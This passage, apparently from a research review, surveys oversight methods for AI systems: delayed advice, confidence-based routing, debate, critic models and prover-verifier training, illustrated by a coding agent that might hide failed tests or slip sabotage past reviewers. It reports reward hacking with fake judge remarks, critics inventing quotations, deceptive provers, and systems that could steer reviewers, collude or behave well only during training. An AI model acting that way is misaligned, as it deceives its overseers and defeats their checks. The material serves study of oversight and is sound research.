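The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, 11% of those who enjoy demanding mental work got both the ingredient and its replacement right with the delays, compared with 2% without them. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient itself, so people who dislike such work may still benefit on simpler decisions.

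Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. The measures were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy demanding thought. The paper also describes a study in which showing only part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the whole solution worked better. Withholding information can evidently leave people without what they need to find a mistake.

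Delaying advice may also give overseers a chance to notice that they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who saw AI advice were less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more likely to override the advice, but they were still less willing to admit uncertainty than people without AI advice. An engineer who doesn't understand a change should pass it to someone who does, and may be more likely to do so if they haven't yet read a confident description of it.

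A first answer gives little protection if it is a guess. Jones and colleagues had students answer every question before hearing from the AI, and many still switched to wrong answers. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, freelancers also gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, but the questions were mostly outside their expertise. A capable system could wait for the overseer's weak first opinion and then argue against it. The engineer would have to read most of a 1,400-line change to form a strong opinion of it, and they don't have time.

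A version that takes less work might show the engineer only the title and the list of changed files at first, and have them write down what the change could break. They could then check whether the description and the tests deal with those risks. This would make it harder for the agent to steer what the engineer checks, though if the agent could see the engineer's list of risks, it would be able to identify the ones the engineer had missed.

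What overseers see after their verdict matters too, as the effect of feedback on Jones and colleagues' students showed.

### Showing people fewer of the AI's answers

If people review only the cases where an AI is unsure, they have more time for each one, which weakens premise 1. Jain and colleagues tried this with an AI fact-checker. It judged the sentences it was confident about, and groups of people who could see its quotations judged the rest by majority vote. This combination was right about 91.3% of the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

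*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a wider range of questions, including science, reading comprehension and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people without help from the study's AI was right 49.9% of the time. Sending the AI's less confident cases to people raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

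The researchers then tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the AI divided the question into smaller ones, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the AI combined the results. The table shows people's accuracy on 122 of these questions, split by whether the AI's own answer was right.

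| Help | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two most likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing two answers clearly helped when the AI was right, but the smaller gain when it was wrong could be due to chance. People's overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%, mostly because they adopted its right answers. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion and overlook the second, even when it was right. A system that chooses the two answers and their order could therefore leave out the right one or put it where people are less likely to pick it.

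Dividing questions into smaller ones helped with reading comprehension and with questions that required several separate facts. It failed on every question about deception, though there were at most ten from each of three sets. In one case, an AI tutor had secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent had moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself. This was not deliberate concealment, but a misaligned system in the same role could divide questions this way to keep people from looking at the deception.

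Confidence was also least useful on the deception questions. Between a case the AI judged correctly and one it judged wrongly, its confidence was higher on the correct one only about half the time. In one set of conversations, however, people were better at noticing social manipulation, such as an attempt to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats, such as disguised links. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest that companies could assign cases by type of threat instead of by confidence.

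A misaligned agent could also avoid review by reporting high confidence in the changes it wanted to get through. To counter this, a company could send reviewers a random sample of the changes the agent says it is sure about. Suppose ten of these changes contain sabotage, each has a 5% chance of entering the sample, and reviewers accept 55% of the sabotaged changes they see, as in the earlier example. The chance of catching at least one is then about 20%. If reviewers accepted only 10% of the sabotaged changes they saw, the chance would be about 37%, so even very good reviewers would need a larger sample to make detection likely.

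## Having a second AI argue against the explanation

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing verdicts before a judge who knows less than they do. This setup is meant to stop a system from making only a weak case against the answer it is promoting, by giving that case to a second AI that wins only if the first loses. The method targets premise 3.

### How a debate is meant to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AIs each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose anything false or misleading that the other says.

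Suppose a second AI, acting as critic, replies to the coding agent that listed twelve passed tests and left out three failures. The critic points to the log entry for one of the failed tests, in which a user logged in with an expired password. The agent answers that this test is out of date because the company no longer makes passwords expire. The critic quotes the company's current security policy, which still requires passwords to expire. The engineer can settle the dispute by reading one log entry and one paragraph of the policy instead of 1,400 lines of code.

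The critic could reveal the omission because it had access to the same records as the agent. An equally well-informed opponent removes the uncertainty that lets the managers in Dye's model hide bad news.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a false answer has to keep its story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

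In some cases it is easy to see why the claim would hold. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers, which is slow, although testing whether a single number is prime is quick. Suppose one AI misstates how many primes there are below a million. It must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts has to be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the first AI divides that half in two, and so on. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without counting the primes.

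A claim that a program is secure is harder to divide into parts that can be checked separately, and the opponent has to find the flaw before it can point to it. Later theoretical work, including *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), has tried to reduce how much computation the honest side needs.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance, since it could then adapt its claim to the pixels already shown.

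The liar succeeded mainly on the digits 8 and 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater could not show a blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. Similarly, a critic in a code review would need to be able to point out missing tests as well as failed ones.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

The first successful experiments with written arguments used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could quote short passages, and software showed the judge which quotations were accurate. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an assigned answer.

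Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, and then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in their place. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used only AI debaters, with both people and AI models as judges. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

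| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models | 54% | 76% |

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. Judges in debates also needed to see less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent doesn't refute it.

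Debate had no advantage over a single consultant when GPT-4 did the arguing, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. In debates, GPT-4 also repeated quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's points.

This suggests that consultancy gets worse as the consultant gets more skilled, and Khan and colleagues tested that. They made their AI models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 drafts of each argument and using another model to pick the most convincing. More persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. One reason may be that developers had already trained these models to give correct answers, so they started out better at defending the truth and had more room to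 improve at defending falsehoods. Nothing offsets that improvement in a consultancy, but in a debate the honest side improves too, and in these experiments it improved more.

That result matters for premise 3 because it means a more capable system need not be harder to oversee if an equally capable one opposes it. But Khan and colleagues expect the result to depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story that fits its answer, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to tell.

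### When the judge already has the facts

Debaters can help a judge who can't see the text by quoting from it. Overseers of advanced AI may instead have all the material but be unable to understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and the interpretation of images.

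Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. But consultancy is easy to beat, so Kenton and colleagues also had the judges answer without help. When the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, all but the weakest judge did better after a debate than alone. Giving judges the text worked better still. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and the strongest judge did worse on text-only questions after a debate.

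Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the AI argued for the answer it would have given itself. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, which is a bad sign for the open consultancy that Roger defended. When a second AI argued against the choice, judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Because the AI had chosen the right answer 84% of the time, the best judge's overall accuracy on the text-only questions was about the same with or without an opponent. An overseer worried about a misaligned system would still prefer debate, since such a system would try hardest to get its rare wrong answers accepted.

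### People who already have an opinion

Readers of an unfamiliar story begin with no view about what happened. But Irving and colleagues worried that people with a mistaken belief might keep it whatever the honest debater said. Two later studies tested this.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as one comparing how well homemade cloth masks and surgical masks block the virus. Each person gave a first verdict, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then gave a final verdict. GPT-4o played both roles and could cite reference sources. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

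| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy came mainly from people who accepted the consensus, because consultancy made them less accurate. Consultants turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one in 22.9% of these people's sessions, compared with 8.6% for debates. Among the sceptics, debate's 4.7-point advantage could be due to chance.

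Accuracy fell only slightly after consultancy, but the way people judged changed a lot. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, so we can calculate how often people agreed with the consultant's position before and after hearing it.

| | Agreed with a right consultant | Agreed with a wrong consultant | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 61.9% | 39.1% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
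| Final verdict | 83.9% | 62.6% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

People's agreement with the consultant rose by more than 20 points whether it was right or wrong. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones hardly changed, but their threshold for accepting a claim fell steeply, as it did for AI judges who read explanations in Cai and colleagues' experiment. A debate doesn't produce this one-sided pressure. Assuming people in the debates made errors equally often on true and false claims, their d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, rose from about 0.67 to 1.05.

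Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 human participants and much stronger debaters. Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about each topic. For example, someone who wrongly believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed would tend to misjudge a specific claim about how the United States regulated them.

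Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the group that read a debate, a statistically significant increase, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the group that questioned a consultant. The comparison between the groups is less reliable, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The groups were also small (the percentages imply about 90 people for debate and 80 for consultancy), so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be chance.

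Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. It is therefore unclear whether people had corrected their general belief or only their view of the claim debated.

### Several judges

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote among several judges might reduce the effect of individual biases. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the verdicts people gave before and after reading debates. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. With each vote weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study for human judges. Confidence was a useful guide because confident people were right more often. Across the debate groups, 61.3% of all final verdicts were correct, compared with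 74.0% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Voting can help only if the debate has made the typical judge right more than half the time. Suppose three people vote and their errors are independent. If each is right 57.6% of the time, the majority is right 61% of the time. If each is right 41.3% of the time, as people were before the debates, the majority is right 37% of the time. A panel of engineers with the same misconception about the login service would therefore be more likely to reach a wrong verdict than any one of them.

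People who read a debate and then discussed it in small groups didn't become more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Collecting independent votes would take less time and avoid giving a persuasive colleague extra influence.

### Rhetoric in debates

The debaters in these studies tried to win, but no one had told them to exploit weaknesses in human judgement. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested debates in which one side exploits these weaknesses. They generated debates about four short detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the evidence freely but could not invent any.

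The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four human tendencies: giving too much weight to early information, preferring longer answers, trusting technical language and overlooking faulty logic. They left the other side's words unchanged. They rewrote the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

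Compared with a debate in which neither side used the techniques, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the techniques from the liar to the honest debater would therefore raise the honest side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study can't establish which of them work.

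The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. But people answered the questions about bias only after giving their verdict, so they may also have been quicker to call an argument biased when they already disagreed with it.

Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI model's verdict. They also prevented the other side from adapting to the changes, whereas a real opponent could have pointed out the faulty logic or explained the jargon.

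The study also found that people were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same order in all its debates, so the gap may instead be due to some stories being easier to solve.

### Why the results with people differ

Liu and colleagues measured how much presentation can change a verdict, but did not compare debate with consultancy or with people's unaided judgement. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues measured whether debate improves on what people believed before. The findings are compatible, because debate may help on average and still favour the side with better rhetoric.

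The effect sizes are a reason for caution, though. A loss of 8.6 points would more than cancel the 6.9-point gain after debate in Rahman and colleagues' study and would cancel about half of the 16.3-point gain in Carro and colleagues' study. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and such a loss would occur only if the techniques helped the false side alone. If both debaters learned to use them, the advantages might roughly cancel out, but the verdicts would depend less on the evidence.

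The kind of dispute also matters, because an opponent is most useful when the other side has said something false or left out a decisive fact. Michael and colleagues' judges often went wrong in consultancies because they never saw the key passage, and debaters in the COVID-19 study could cite published research against a false claim. In the detective stories, neither side could make up evidence, so they mostly debated how to interpret facts that both accepted. A critic therefore had no lie to expose, as with the false accounts that Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe. The innocent suspect was also the one whom readers of the original story had been most inclined to blame, and participants' average accuracy was only about 52%.

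Participants' comments fit this account. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as motive. The researchers didn't assign people to focus on physical evidence, so the difference may come from who chose to do so or from which stories they read. An experiment could test whether telling people to judge each claim by its evidence makes them more accurate.

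For the pull request, this suggests that a critic would help more with the failed tests than with a dispute about whether an unusual design is risky, because the engineer can look up a test result. A judgement about risk may depend on which AI explains its view better, as may a decision about whether a new model is safe to deploy.

None of these methods made people reliable. After debates, they still judged only about 70% of the COVID-19 claims and 58% of the claims about science and technology correctly. Debate led to higher accuracy, 84% and 88%, in the experiments where software guaranteed that the quotations were genuine and the stories contained the answers.

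### AI models as judges

People can't judge a debate about every pull request, so a company would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues used several AI models as judges, all of which they considered weaker than the debaters. The table shows results for judges that weren't told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
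| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant. Most of these models had much more prior knowledge of the topics than the human participants did, so a debate gave them little new information, and it always included a capable argument for the wrong answer.

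The researchers also told some judges to hold a false general belief about the topic, to imitate people who start out mistaken. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. An AI model told to hold a false belief may not change its mind as a mistaken person would, so this is weak evidence about how judges with real misconceptions would respond to debate.

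Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When every judge on a panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion tended to pull the minority towards the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In panels of three, judges instructed to hold the true belief gave up a correct minority view 25.8% of the time, and those instructed to hold the false belief gave up an incorrect one 17.7% of the time. Mixing models from different developers reversed that pattern, and discussion then raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

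Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, found that the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their errors.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, a strong AI solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic based on the same model says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Neither has to defend an answer it believes is wrong. A weaker AI judge, which can see the whole problem, then decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

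The table shows results for five pairs of models. The score averages how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. The last two columns come from a review of the judge's correct verdicts, and show how often the judge had worked through the solution itself rather than relying on what the other AIs had said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
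|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found two differences between these groups. Where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

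In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that was not enough. A critic has to know something the judge doesn't, which also helps explain Kenton and colleagues' results. Debaters with a text the judge couldn't see had an obvious advantage over the judge, and they usually helped. Debaters with the same information as the judge had a smaller advantage or none.

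In the successful pairs, the critic lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. This means the judges got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, rather than just stricter. None of the five instructions that Cai and colleagues gave their judges worked as well.

The explanation is a promising hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions were present in three pairs and both were absent in two, so the results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

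Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. One critique may therefore be enough when a company only needs a verdict, although *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a further round helped a weakened judge when researchers used debate for training.

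### Adding a critic to code review

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained critic models to point out problems in code written by AI. The critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but they also described bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

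A critic that reports imaginary bugs wastes the engineer's time, but one that misses real bugs is more dangerous. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, especially on the puzzles. If an engineer has learned that the critic usually finds problems, its approval will make a bad change look safer.

Suppose an engineer working alone accepts 55% of sabotaged changes, as in the earlier example. A critic then finds the flaw in 70% of them, and the engineer accepts only 5% of those. The engineer trusts the critic enough to accept 90% of the changes it approves. The engineer now accepts about 31% of the sabotaged changes, down from 55%. But if the critic approves every sabotaged change, because it shares the agent's blind spots or aims, the engineer accepts 90% of them and would have done better without a critic.

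A company could reduce this risk by using a critic from a different developer and by planting known flaws to see how many the critic reports. It could also have the critic occasionally object to a change the company knows is sound, to test whether engineers and AI judges check the critic's claims. These tests would measure the two conditions Elasky and colleagues identified, at least for the kinds of flaw that were planted.

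## Training AI systems to give explanations that can be checked

A critic used only at review time leaves the coding agent unchanged. If training for approval has taught the agent to describe faulty changes convincingly, it will keep doing so, and the critic will have to catch each faulty change. Developers could instead target premise 4 by changing what the agent learns, rewarding explanations that hold up against a critic or that a weaker system can check.

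### Training against a critic

Debate was proposed as a training method, but most experiments have only had existing models argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) first showed that training models to win debates can make their judge more accurate. Its debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a model in ordinary training chooses its own answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested debate in that more realistic setting, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts replace human ratings.

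The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on competition mathematics problems:

1. A generator reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short reply.
3. A smaller and weaker model judges eight times whether the generator's final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

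The judge stayed the same throughout. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one version of the model without a critic and another by rewarding right answers directly.

| What training rewarded | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

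Adding the critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points, which is 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer who lacks the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

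The judge's verdicts also stayed informative for much longer with a critic. Without one, the generator learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

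When the researchers repeated the training on a fifth of the problems, persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the problem, while each problem may need different mathematics. If so, a model that learns to mislead its judge on a few tasks could also mislead it on many others.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the researchers had the generator set out its solution in short numbered steps to make it easier to check, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

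It is less clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the generator. In the Google DeepMind team's early tests, critics that didn't learn gave no benefit. But the paper cites Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of many outputs and found that improving the critic added little.

### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing long replies, which the judge favoured, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised the critic for exceeding them. They expect training with debate to lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

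Despite the limits, the critic learned to argue against correct solutions. It was instructed to confirm them, and early in training it often did, but later it rarely did because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Its critiques identified real gaps in the reasoning, but they also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's own summary of the work, defends this behaviour by comparing the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Only the generator's first answer is used after training, so the critic's honesty matters only through its effect on the generator. That is a reasonable defence of the training method, but an engineer who used the same critic to review a pull request would get objections to almost everything. The researchers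 also concede that a word limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

In a similar experiment that the paper describes, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The Google DeepMind team attributes the difference in results mainly to the problems used. Wells and colleagues chose easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to leave room for improvement.

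If problems are so easy that nine in ten solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most one debate in ten, so it has more to gain from attacking correct solutions. Solutions to harder problems contain more real errors, and a word limit makes bluffing less effective. But in both experiments the critic had the same incentive to get every solution rejected, so the Google DeepMind result may depend on keeping the two sides balanced.

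A generator can improve even while its critic misleads the judge. If the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, a correct solution earns twice as much reward on average. The generator learns to give whichever kind of solution the judge accepts more often, as in Roger's argument for open consultancy.

The Google DeepMind team also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, though the generator's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

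A critic may also be able to tell whether a solution is correct but unable to convince the judge. The researchers trained a critic on the right answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict.

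To test something closer to a misaligned system, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Accuracy started low, but training overrode the instruction and accuracy reached about its usual peak. The researchers call this a mild test, and an instruction is a weak substitute for a goal the system itself has. A system that knew it was in training could solve the problems honestly until training ended. The method also assumes that both sides are trying to win, and the researchers warn that already misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge.

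### Training against a weaker checker

Rewarding right answers avoids the problem of a gullible judge, but it can produce work that people can't follow. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model this way on school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

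Kirchner and colleagues' alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The prover writes many solutions, some right and some wrong, and the verifier learns to tell them apart.
2. The researchers tell the prover to be either helpful or deceptive. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the deceptive role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that do.
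3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and train a fresh verifier on the mixture.
4. The prover then starts again against the new verifier, which is harder to fool with the old tricks.

The game is designed to achieve two properties that computer scientists require of a proof system. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct solutions from the helpful prover. Soundness means that it rejects every wrong solution, however the deceptive prover presents it. The researchers could test soundness only against particular attacks.

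Some verifiers became harder to fool. After the first round, one built with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack the researchers tried, each lasting up to 8,000 training steps. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round four. Even smaller verifiers were too weak for the method to work. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust either, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. This is a reason to be cautious about having a copy of the coding agent review its work.

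Human contractors took no part in the training, but they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, and the helpful prover got substantially more of the problems right than the original model had.

The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive prover's solutions, though that finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues admit had design flaws. The finding is plausible because each new verifier learned from the deceptive solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers, while the contractors had no such practice. The training therefore helps an overseer whose system has learned the helpful role. It offers less protection against a system that behaves like the deceptive prover, unless the overseer is the trained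 verifier or has studied similar errors.

Training for clearer solutions limited gains in accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' final accuracy at about 60% and 80%, respectively. The game also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues could only hope that clear writing would carry over to other work.

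Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the job between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 56.9% with the translator, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues'. Kim and Lee note that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of its low score. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

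A translated solution may not reflect how the solver reached its answer, but this matters little if the overseer is only judging the answer. When the solver is wrong, however, a translator that keeps its answer has the same task as a deceptive prover, making a wrong answer convincing. Kim and Lee's training penalised especially convincing translations of wrong answers, which again requires knowing which answers are wrong.

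### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

A critic may know that an argument contains a flaw and still lose the debate because it can't find the flaw. Suppose the coding agent supports its claim that the login service is secure with 1,000 smaller claims, all of which must hold. One is false, but each is hard to check, and neither the agent nor the critic knows which one is false. A critic that can examine only 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding the false one.

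Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it arose unplanned in experiments. It undermines the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. One solution, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier work on doubly-efficient debate, is to make the debater write out its whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a pull request, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would require much of the effort that debate was supposed to save.

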